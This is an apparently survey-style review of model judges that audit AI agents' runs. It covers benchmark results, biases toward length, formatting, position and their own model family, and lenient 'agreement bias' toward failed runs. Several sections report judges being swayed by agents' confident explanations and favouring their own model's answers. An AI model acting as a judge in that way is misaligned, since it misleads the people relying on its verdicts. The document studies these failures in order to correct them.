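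The length of the runs may explain much of the remaining disagreement. More than a third of the phone runs had eight screenshots or fewer, and almost all had 48 or fewer, so the simple judge could see nearly everything and selecting screenshots couldn't help much. On longer web runs, a judge can more easily overlook the one screen that shows a cheaper car or a wrong figure. MobileJudgeBench also didn't include the Universal Verifier. Microsoft had tuned that verifier on its own runs, but nobody had tuned the elaborate methods in MobileJudgeBench on the benchmark's runs.

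For short runs, then, an auditor can reasonably start with a simple prompt and a strong model. Image quality may also matter. At about the same cost, the simple judge with GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurrier ones.

### Judges that collect their own evidence

A judge that reads a recording sees only what the agent displayed. If an agent edits a document but never saves it, the last screenshot may still look correct. A judge with access to the computer can open the file to check whether the edit was saved.

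*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to tools helps model judges, using 516 runs on 155 tasks that involved web research, files and databases, or office documents. Each model judged the runs with and without tools for searching the web, querying the database or operating a restored copy of the desktop. With tools, F1 rose from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest for presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points).

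The strongest model without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so access to tools made up for much of the difference between models. But scores in the 70s are still modest, because a judge that passes every run gets an F1 of 67 if half of the runs are successes. Shi and colleagues also left out subjective and ambiguous tasks, and shopping and travel searches whose prices change too quickly to reproduce. Those choices make a benchmark more dependable, but they exclude requests like the one for a quiet laptop.

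*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge with stricter rules about evidence. The judge inspects the app before writing its rubric to learn, for instance, where a notes app stores its files. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric without looking at the run, because the agent's behaviour might influence the criteria. VeriCUA limits that risk by requiring every mandatory criterion to come from the user's instruction. An agent's claim to have finished can prompt a check, but it can't satisfy a criterion. The judge needs a reading from stored data to confirm a criterion and two separate checks to reject one. If it can do neither, it may abstain.

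On Android tasks, VeriCUA passed 7.7% of failed runs, while a judge that read only the recording passed 15.4%. The rates were 13.9% and 27.9% on desktop tasks, and 5.4% and 24.8% on scientific software. VeriCUA reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of runs, depending on the environment, and 89% to 95% of those verdicts were right. Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as failures, which keeps false positives low but makes the judge miss successes; on scientific software, it recognised only 60% of them. An audit would do better to send undecided runs to a person, since counting them as failures lowers the measured success rate and dropping them could leave out the hardest tasks.

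The reference labels in that test came from the benchmarks' checking programs, and programs of this kind rejected many real successes in AgentRewardBench. In a separate test on recorded runs, Sun and colleagues had another model review cases where VeriCUA's verdict suggested that the reference label was wrong. The reviewing model did not know the source of each verdict, and it agreed with VeriCUA 63% of the time. Because the reviewer was also a model, this is only weak evidence that the labels were wrong.

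Access is the main obstacle for live services. On Android, the researchers saved a copy of the whole device at the end of each run. A company auditing agents' work for real users would need permission to look at the users' files and accounts, and would have to look before anything changed.

### Judging every step

An outcome verdict doesn't show how far a failed agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The judge, a version of GPT-5.6, answered the same questions after reading the whole run at once.

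The scores below are Macro-F1, and the human ones come from a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | Best-reasoning setting of GPT-5.6-Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

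The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at recognising impossible ones. The annotators marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. Explicit reasoning made this worse, since the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible without it. Feasibility can be hard to establish from a run, because a menu option that seems missing may be in a submenu the agent never opened. Progress can also be ambiguous. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer.

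These results support using a model to count completed subgoals. They give much less support for using one to decide who is to blame when an agent gets stuck, because blame depends on whether the subgoal was possible. Records of each step can still show wasted actions that a verdict on the outcome leaves out. In some runs, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took more than 50 steps that served none of them.

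### Why benchmarks report better judges than separate tests do

New benchmark papers often check their own judge against people, usually in an appendix, and the results tend to look reassuring. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 for the judge in its iPhone benchmark. The judge in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reached 0.85 on one type of violation, and the one in *Shopping Companion* may have reached 0.90.

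Studies designed to test judges give lower and more varied figures. In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, kappas ranged from 0.13 to 0.64. The accuracies in MobileJudgeBench imply kappas from about 0.54 to 0.82, with a typical judge at about 0.7. WebVoyager reported a kappa of 0.70 for its own judge on 300 tasks, but Rosset and colleagues measured 0.31 and 0.13 for that judge on different agents and tasks, with a different version of the model.

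Part of the gap comes from the researchers' choice of runs. All 128 runs in the iOSWorld check came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and AgentRewardBench shows how much a judge's errors can differ between agents. The difficulty of the runs matters even more. VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of a large set of recorded runs but 70.4% of a hard subset. A judge that read the same recordings in a single pass fell from 82.2% to 57.4%. Either judge will score well on a random sample from a benchmark with many obvious successes and failures.

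Some runs are easy to judge almost without reading them. In AgentRewardBench, 707 of the 1,302 runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, and people marked 94% of those as failures. A rule that marked all of these runs as failures and all the others as successes would have an accuracy of 75% and a kappa of about 0.48 without using any screenshots. That kappa is higher than both of WebJudge's with o4-mini, although those come from different runs. An auditor can calculate the same baseline for her own sample to see how much the judge improves on it.

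Benchmark judges also get more information about what the user wanted. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Its judge receives the user's profile, details that the agent could learn only by asking, and a rubric written for that task that covers the right restaurant, time and number of people, so it can compare the booking with known answers. A judge that works from a company's logs has to infer what the user meant first, and it may infer wrongly. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of their verifier's improvement in kappa.

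Benchmark designers usually remove unclear tasks as well. In iOSWorld, people carried out all 175 candidate tasks by hand, and 44 needed corrections. OSWorld-Pro removed tasks with vague goals, divided the rest into small subgoals, and had annotators spend 5 to 20 hours on each task. Its annotators and reviewers agreed with kappas of 0.85 to 0.99, while Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators reached only 0.57 with one another on whole web tasks. A model judge has a much more consistent target to match when people agree as well as they did in OSWorld-Pro.

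Finally, researchers may test a judge on the same runs they used to improve it. The Universal Verifier's kappa on the in-house set rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 rounds of changes, each scored against the same 140 runs. Even with identical prompts, its kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 between attempts, so the best round's score would overstate the judge's quality. An auditor who adjusts a judge's prompt should set some labelled runs aside until the prompt is final.

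## What sways a model judge besides fulfilment?

Labelled runs show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. Suppose a user asks for a quiet gaming laptop, and the judge passes an agent that recommended a loud one. The judge may have missed the review about the fans, or the agent's three confident paragraphs about the cooling system may have swayed it. The difference matters to an auditor because, in the second case, the judge might fail another agent that recommended the same laptop in one line.

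Researchers separate these causes by holding fulfilment fixed and changing one other feature. They could show a judge the same laptop with a one-line explanation and with three paragraphs that add no facts. The laptop is equally loud both times, so any change in the verdict comes from the explanation. When the judge chooses between two versions, a simple measure is

bias = share of choices for the version with the feature − share for the version without it

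A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always picks the version with the feature. Researchers can't change which model wrote a text, so they test for favouritism by keeping the text fixed and changing the judge.

MT-Bench, a 2023 set of questions with human preferences between chatbots' answers, made several of these biases well known. Its model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. AlpacaEval, which ranks models by a judge's preferences, later added a correction for length. Those findings come from older models, and results from newer tests are more mixed.

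### Overrating by small search judges

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 3. The models labelled passages from the TREC web-search collections of 2019 and 2020, using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. Their labels were above the human ones far more often than below:

| | Labels above the human label | Labels below the human label | Cohen's kappa |
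|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | 19% to 45% | 2% to 11% | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Four grades | 45% to 67% | 5% to 12% | 0.09 to 0.24 |

Most of the errors were mild, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. Some of the imbalance toward overrating could be noise. A passage that people graded 0 can only be overrated, so random guessing would produce mostly overrating in a collection full of irrelevant passages.

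The models also chose between pairs of passages with different human grades, seeing each pair in both orders. In 24% to 45% of pairs, they switched to the other passage when the order changed. They switched nearly a third of the time even when one passage was among the best for its query and the other was irrelevant. When a model made the same choice in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Yu and colleagues count the reversals as ties and treat them as a form of overrating, but the reversals are also clear evidence that position affected the choice.

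The models' confidence, measured by the probability they gave to their chosen label, hardly fell when they were wrong. On yes-or-no labels, every model averaged over 95% confidence for both correct and incorrect verdicts. In about three-quarters of the reversed pairs, the model was more than 95% confident in both of its contradictory choices. An auditor therefore couldn't find these models' mistakes by rechecking only low-confidence verdicts.

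Yu and colleagues tested the effect of length by having Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages without changing their meaning. Shortening consistently lowered the grades. Lengthening tended to raise low grades but could also lower high ones. Noise could produce that pattern, since a grade already at the top of the scale can only fall. The effect of shortening is less likely to be noise, but Gemini also checked its own rewrites, so some short versions may have lost a detail that mattered.

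Sharing words with the query also affected a passage's grade. When the researchers added a sentence that answered the query without using its words, most models gave the passage a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Adding the query itself often raised the grade even though it answered nothing, which a website owner could exploit.

None of this shows how larger models behave. Some of them also overrate search results, as GPT-5 mini did with the Brazilian legal documents, but each of the other biases needs separate evidence from larger models.

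### Length

One proposed cause of length bias is training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length is often a reasonable guide to quality, because longer answers often contain more information.

In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) tested whether model judges reward padding. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias towards the longer version was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have raised the two Gemini judges' bias scores. In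 another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise useful length, even though three of them also rewarded padding.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, so the disagreement isn't due to newer models. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, a single prompt, and models with their reasoning turned off. Their correlation is also surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should prefer longer answers slightly more often if those answers tend to be better. Soumik's padded pairs test length bias more directly.

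For the newest models, the evidence that length sways a judge is only a correlation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. After controlling for which model wrote the answer, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The study didn't pad any answers to test the effect of length, so some of the longer ones may have deserved their higher rank.

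Both model judges and people tend to prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, model judges' preference for longer responses was 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

A preference for more informative answers can make a judge look accurate. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. The more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of the pairs, so always choosing it would have been right about 68% of the time. The judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

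Controlling for length, as AlpacaEval does, reduces the reward for padding, but it can also penalise useful detail, such as a sentence about fan noise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content, and that correcting a single bias during training can push a model towards exploiting others. If the user asked only for a product, an auditor can instead hide the agent's explanation and show the judge the product page.

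### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiment. The judges compared answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but the four judges with the strongest bias favoured it more than people did. On a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

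Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict lowered the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Converting every answer to plain text should remove the bias more completely, but it would also hide formatting that the user requested, such as a comparison table.

There is much less evidence on fluency and tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident, authoritative writing among known biases but doesn't test it. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* warns that judges can pass failures because they favour fluent model-generated behaviour. Its remedy is to train the judge on trusted demonstrations paired with the agent's alternatives at the same point in a task. An auditor could test the effect of tone by giving the judge the same trajectory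 with a confident closing message and with a hesitant one.

### Order of presentation

In the overrating study, reversals were most common when two passages were close in quality. This suggests that position settles the choice when the judge can't tell which is better. Position bias varies widely among larger models. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was only 1.3 points, much smaller than GPT-5.4's, so a newer or larger model isn't always less biased.

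Harder questions made some judges less stable. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 8% of its choices on MT-Bench and 25% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 40% fewer reversals on the harder set than on MT-Bench.

A high reversal rate can also show that the cause is position and not just noise. Suppose a judge picks one of two answers with probability p, whatever their order. The chance that it makes different choices on two tries is

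2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older families of open models reversed 55.4% of their choices, and that Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. Random inconsistency of this kind can't explain rates above 50%.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie if its choices differ. This cancels the effect of position but doubles the number of judgements and discards some correct verdicts. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, swapping raised the agreement of Soumik's five judges with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On comparisons where one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal, swapping lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points, because every tie counted as a mistake. An auditor can avoid some of that loss by sending the pairs on which the judge changed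 its choice to a person.

Order can affect grades even when a judge scores results individually instead of comparing pairs, if it grades them in batches. An earlier experiment found that the relevance of the first documents in a batch influenced the grades of later ones. Grading each item in a separate call avoids this but requires sending the instructions every time.

### Text from the same model

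Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was close to the largest possible for it, because the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.

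Counting how often a judge picks its own answers would have been a misleading measure of its bias toward them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also preferred them. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, yet still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

Awuni and colleagues found the same problem when they tested whether judges favour models from their own family. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen 2.5 appeared biased by 16 points and Yi 1.5 appeared neutral, but this partly reflected answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same answers, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points. The average across four families was 6.7 points, larger than eight of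 the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten they used for comparison.

Familiarity is one proposed explanation for why judges favour text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as probable, word for word, as text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that hiding the authors' names doesn't remove self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Length doesn't seem to explain the bias, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that controlling for it left estimates of self-preference and family preference almost unchanged.

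A model may also hold consistent opinions. If it believes one treatment is best, it will recommend that treatment and then give high ranks to answers that do the same. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues, so it isn't yet clear whether a model judges its own answers more accurately than its rivals do.

Stating criteria doesn't reduce self-preference much. The average was 1.22 places with a five-part rubric and 1.26 without one. A mixed panel of judges dilutes the bias because each model controls only one vote, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and every extra judge adds to the cost. In Awuni and colleagues' test, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel that represented all four model families equally. It is safer to exclude an agent's own model and related models from judging it, although different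 agents then face different judges, some stricter than others.

### Rankings and rewritten text

Search evaluation adds another possibility, that a judge might favour rankings produced by similar models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared model-based search rankings with artificial ones built from the human relevance labels. These are some of their nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 TREC queries:

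| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Reordered by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Simple keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The artificial ranking scored much higher than the seven model-based rankings on human labels, but the model judge scored all seven above it. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards rankers built on language models.

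That interpretation is less certain because the keyword search's score rose about as much under the model judge (0.206) as the Gemini ranking's did (0.200), although a score that starts higher has less room to rise. The researchers built the artificial ranking from the human labels, which gave it an unusual advantage under those labels. Any other judge, including another person, would have lowered its score, which is why Parry and colleagues' human ranking barely beat the best search systems. Changing the judge can therefore explain much of the lost lead, but probably not why a model-based ranking finished 0.083 ahead. Some of that gap probably comes from the ranker and the judge making the same mistakes.

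Balog and colleagues found no bias towards model-written text. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites got slightly more low grades and no more high ones than the originals. Substituting rewrites into the artificial rankings changed the scores from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020, but neither change was statistically significant. Combining rewritten text with a model-based ranker also made almost no difference.

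These results are compatible with the self-preference found by Ansari and colleagues. Rewriting a passage changes its wording but should keep its facts, while two models answering a medical question may choose different facts and recommendations. The null result covers only one rewriter and one judge, but it suggests that having a model polish an existing text doesn't necessarily raise its relevance grade.

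### Readiness to approve an agent's run

Model judges can be too lenient even when they don't see the agent's explanations. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this "agreement bias". They gave 14 models screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on web and desktop tasks, but none of the text the agents wrote. The models recognised 80% to 96% of the successes but only 34% to 78% of the failures, with GPT-5 recognising the most failures.

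A judge could approve a failed run because it was too lenient or because it couldn't recognize the mistake. Andrade and colleagues argue that models can often identify what success requires but fail to apply that knowledge once they are shown a run, and write reasoning that justifies what the agent did. The researchers suggest training may be partly responsible, because it can lead models to confuse what is true with what satisfies a human rater.

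Several common remedies had little effect. On the web tasks, one judge recognised 47% of failures when it reasoned step by step and 48% by majority vote over repeated verdicts. Voting can't help if approval is the most common verdict on a failed run. Using a judge from a different model family didn't solve the problem either. Offering "partial success" as a third option did help. Without it, the same judge recognised only 36% of failures.

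Andrade and colleagues' remedy has two steps:

1. The judge sees only the task and the first screenshot, and describes what a successful run would look like.
2. It then reads the whole run and judges it with that description in view.

For a request to buy the cheapest product in a category, the description might include filtering by category, sorting by price and completing the checkout. The judge is then more likely to detect the failure if the agent just adds the first search result to the basket and stops. As a similar safeguard, the Universal Verifier writes its rubric before seeing the run.

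The remedy raised the share of failures recognised by 8 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 Mini improved from 40% to 65% and GPT-5 from 78% to 87%. The remedy also reduced GPT-5's overestimate of the success rate from 8 points to 2. The improvement adds support for the idea that some of the original errors occurred because the models failed to use knowledge they already had.

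The main drawback is that 13 of the 14 models recognised fewer successes, by 1 to 6 points. In some cases the judge rejected an agent that bought the first result without checking that it was the cheapest, even though the benchmark's program accepted the purchase. If the product was the cheapest, the user got what she asked for, though such an agent may not do as well next time. An auditor who wants a verdict on the outcome should tell the judge to describe the required result separately from the steps.

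The method also needs an extra model call. When Andrade and colleagues used the two-step judge to supervise a web agent as it worked, the agent and judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary judge. The agent's success rate rose from 45% to 54% with the two-step judge, but only to 46% with the ordinary one.

### When the bias differs between agents

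A bias that affects every agent equally can leave their ranking intact, just as evenly spread labelling errors can. In *AudioJudge* (2025), when people had rated two spoken answers equally, all the model judges preferred the longer one. The judges' rankings of the systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, because only about 20% of the comparisons were such ties and the bias didn't favour any particular system.

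Agents often differ in the features that sway judges. Suppose two agents recommend the same loud laptop equally often, but one gives only its name and price while the other adds four smooth, neatly formatted paragraphs. A judge that favours length and formatting will pass the second agent more often, and the audit will show a difference in fulfilment that doesn't exist. Correcting both agents' scores by the same average error rate would leave that difference in place.

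Self-preference almost always affects agents unequally, because a judge can share its model with only some of them. In the medical rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth with 4.39. Excluding each model's ranking of its own answers changes the averages to about 4.67 and 4.47, so the two swap places. Judges' readiness to approve also varies between agents. Andrade and colleagues found this bias more severe for runs by stronger agents.

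Before comparing two agents, an auditor can check whether their explanations sway the judge by having it score a sample of each agent's actions twice, once with the agent's explanation and once without. If removing the explanations lowers one agent's pass rate much more than the other's, some of the apparent difference between the agents may come from how they write.

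## How should a judge score an underspecified request?

When a request is underspecified, there may be no single correct verdict, even for an unbiased judge. Suppose a user asks for a quiet laptop, and the agent recommends one that is silent during web browsing but loud during games. Whether it counts as quiet depends on what she uses it for, which she hasn't said, so one judge may reasonably pass the recommendation while another fails it.

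### Ambiguous requests and missing details

An underspecified request either has several reasonable readings or lacks a detail that the agent needs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, apply that distinction to three parts of a request. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do. For a laptop shopper, the six combinations might look like this:

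| Part of the request | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out a quiet laptop for me" could mean recommend one or buy one | "Here are some laptops under $800" sets no task |
| Context | "Order it from my usual shop", when she uses two | "Order a charger for my laptop", when the agent doesn't know the model |
| Constraint | "Don't spend much on extras" may or may not allow a $90 warranty | She never mentions that the agent must ask before using her saved card |

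A judge can often list the possible meanings of an ambiguous request and check the result against each one. If the user regularly buys from two shops, for example, "the usual shop" must be one of them. But a missing detail may have too many possible values to list. If the user asks for a laptop charger without naming the model, the laptop could be any of hundreds, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong, and the agent has to look up the model or ask.

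In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their queries to deep-research agents, which search many sources and write long reports. Three junior researchers used one for their own work over two weeks and rewrote their query whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 original queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or place), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (such as which things to compare).

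The sample doesn't show how common underspecified requests are, because it includes only questions that needed another attempt. The researchers may have learned some of the missing terms from the agent's first answer. If so, they had no complete request in mind at the start, and a judge who scored the first answer against the final query would be using a standard that didn't exist when the agent answered.

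### Disagreement without a mistake

People can disagree about a request's purpose even when they see what the user did next. In *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For*, Yu, Limock and Dietze (2022) give the example of "Elbphilharmonie", a concert hall in Hamburg. Someone who searches for it may want to buy tickets, learn about the hall or reach its website. The researchers had two annotators label the purpose of each of 1,378 search missions, which are groups of queries that serve the same need. The possible labels were learning something, reaching a site, carrying out a transaction, and "ambiguous".

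The two annotators chose the same purpose for 913 of the 1,378 missions (66%) and different purposes for 266. For another 134, one annotator chose a purpose and the other chose "ambiguous". Both chose "ambiguous" for the remaining 65. Counting those 65 as agreement gives an agreement rate of 71% and a kappa of about 0.58.

These annotators had more evidence than a judge who reads a single request, since they saw the whole log of each mission, which averaged 6.5 queries. Some of their disagreements were probably slips, or arose because the categories overlap when someone researches a product before buying it. But if someone typed only the hall's name and opened its home page, "wanted tickets" and "wanted to learn about the hall" are both sensible guesses. As with the dysarthria query, more careful annotation wouldn't settle which is right.

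Yu and colleagues removed the 465 missions without an agreed purpose before training a program to classify the rest. That gave them cleaner labels, but an audit that did the same would drop a third of its requests. Agents probably misread those requests more often than the others, so the audit would overstate how often agents succeed.

### Four scoring rules

An auditor who keeps underspecified requests can score them in at least four ways:

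- Match a hidden specification. The judge knows what the user meant, though the agent didn't, and passes only results that fit it.
- Accept any reasonable reading. The result passes if it serves at least one of them.
- Weight the readings by how likely users are to mean each one.
- Credit a clarifying question, if the agent asks one instead of guessing.

The weighted rule gives a result x the score

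score(x) = Σ P(r) × F(x, r)

where the sum covers every reading r, P(r) is the probability that a user means that reading, and F(x, r) is 1 if the result fulfils it and 0 if it doesn't. F can also be a fraction if the result partly fulfils the reading.

Suppose half of the people who search for "Elbphilharmonie" want tickets, 30% want to learn about the hall and 20% want its website. Result A is a ticket agency's page, which serves only the people who want tickets. Result B is a history page on the hall's own website, which serves the other two groups. A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.5. B scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1, also 0.5.

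| How the judge scores | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden specification, user wanted tickets | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden specification, user wanted to learn or to reach the website | 0 | 1 |
| Any reasonable reading | 1 | 1 |
| Readings weighted by probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likeliest reading only | 1 | 0 |

Many judges apply the rule in the last row by default, picking the most natural reading and scoring the result against it. If 1,000 people sent this query, each result would serve about 500 of them, but this judge would report that A served everyone and B served no one. Its verdicts can also reverse after a small change in what people want. If 38% wanted tickets, 40% wanted to learn about the hall and 22% wanted its website, the judge would give A a 0 and B a 1, while the weighted scores would move only to 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B.

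#### Hidden specifications

A hidden specification is the most direct standard when the user writes it. The average score over many users also approaches the weighted score, because each reading appears as often as users intend it. This doesn't hold if someone else writes the specification.

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a short request, such as one for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. It then grades the site against a detailed document that the agents never see. The document may require, for example, that shoppers can't add unavailable items to the cart. A language model wrote each document by expanding an initial request, so it may include requirements that no user had.

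The benchmark partly makes up for this by letting agents learn the requirements. After each round of tests, a model playing the user describes what failed, and the agent tries again. In one set-up, GPT-5.4's score rose from 56.6% in the first round to 90.1% in the third. Some of the gain came from fixing ordinary bugs, but some probably came from learning details that the request had left out. The first-round score therefore partly measures how well an agent guesses those details.

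#### Any reading, weighted readings and questions

Accepting any reasonable reading of the request is fairer to the agent, which has no access to what the user left unsaid. But the rule gives the same score to a result that half of users would want and one that 2% would want. It suits a process score, where the judge decides whether the agent's choice was defensible. It's a poor basis for an outcome verdict because many users whose results pass will not have got what they wanted.

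The weighted rule estimates how many users got what they wanted, but it needs realistic probabilities for each reading of the request. For a common request, an auditor can ask a sample of the people who sent it what they meant. Rare requests have no such sample, and a judge's own guess at the probabilities may give the most weight to the reading it would have chosen anyway. The auditor can check how much the guess affects the score by trying several plausible sets of probabilities.

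A judge can score a clarifying question the same way. Suppose the judge deducts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance, and the agent then serves whichever reading she confirms. Asking scores 0.9, compared with 0.5 for either result. If 95% of people wanted tickets, a ticket page would score 0.95, so asking would be worse. Sometimes an agent can serve every reading at once, for example with a page that links to tickets, the hall's history and its home page. An agent that has to buy one laptop can't do this, so it has more reason to ask.

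The Universal Verifier gives an agent a success for asking about missing information, if nothing else went wrong. If the agent makes an assumption instead, the outcome is a failure when the result doesn't match what the user meant. This encourages useful questions, but it also means that a run can count as a success when the user didn't get what they asked for. The verifier treats an agent that stops at a password request differently, counting that as an outcome failure even though the user is left in the same position. An audit should count runs that end in a question separately, so that readers can see how many users got a result.

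### Primary intent and invented requirements

Rosset and colleagues have their verifier focus on the user's primary intent when deciding whether a reasonable user would consider a task done. They give two examples of results that users may judge differently. In one, the user asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. In the other, the user asks where the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning is, and the agent leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City.

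In the restaurant example, the researchers assume that the user mainly wants a table and is flexible about the site unless she says otherwise. They don't judge the conference example, but an answer that names only the main venue would presumably pass under the same rule. That answer would be enough for someone who is just curious, but not for a researcher in Mexico who is asking because she wants to attend nearby.

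In effect, a judge following this rule scores the most likely reading. This does little harm when one reading dominates. If 90% of diners don't mind which site the agent uses, a pass overstates the weighted score by only 0.1. The error is much larger when opinion is divided, as with the concert hall.

The restaurant case is also less clear than it looks, because the user named a site, and she may have credit there or want all her bookings in one account. A judge that treats named details as optional may score a different request from the one she made. The verifier's list of failure types partly addresses this, since it includes ignoring a specified platform or silently switching to another. A judge could therefore pass the booking and still report the switch, so an auditor could count how often agents override such details.

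Judges also make the opposite mistake of adding requirements the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a rating of at least 8, then give the name and address of the closest coffee shop. An early rubric also required the hotel's total price and street address. The agent got 2 of 8 points under that rubric and 9 of 9 under the improved one.

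The two invented criteria explain only part of that difference. Without them, the agent would have scored 2 of 4 points, or 0.5, still well below the 0.8 needed to pass. The early rubric also gave no points for identifying the hotel, whereas the new one gave full marks for the search and for finding the cheapest hotel. To prevent invented criteria, the researchers tell the model that writes the rubric to include only what the task needs and never to grade information the user didn't request.

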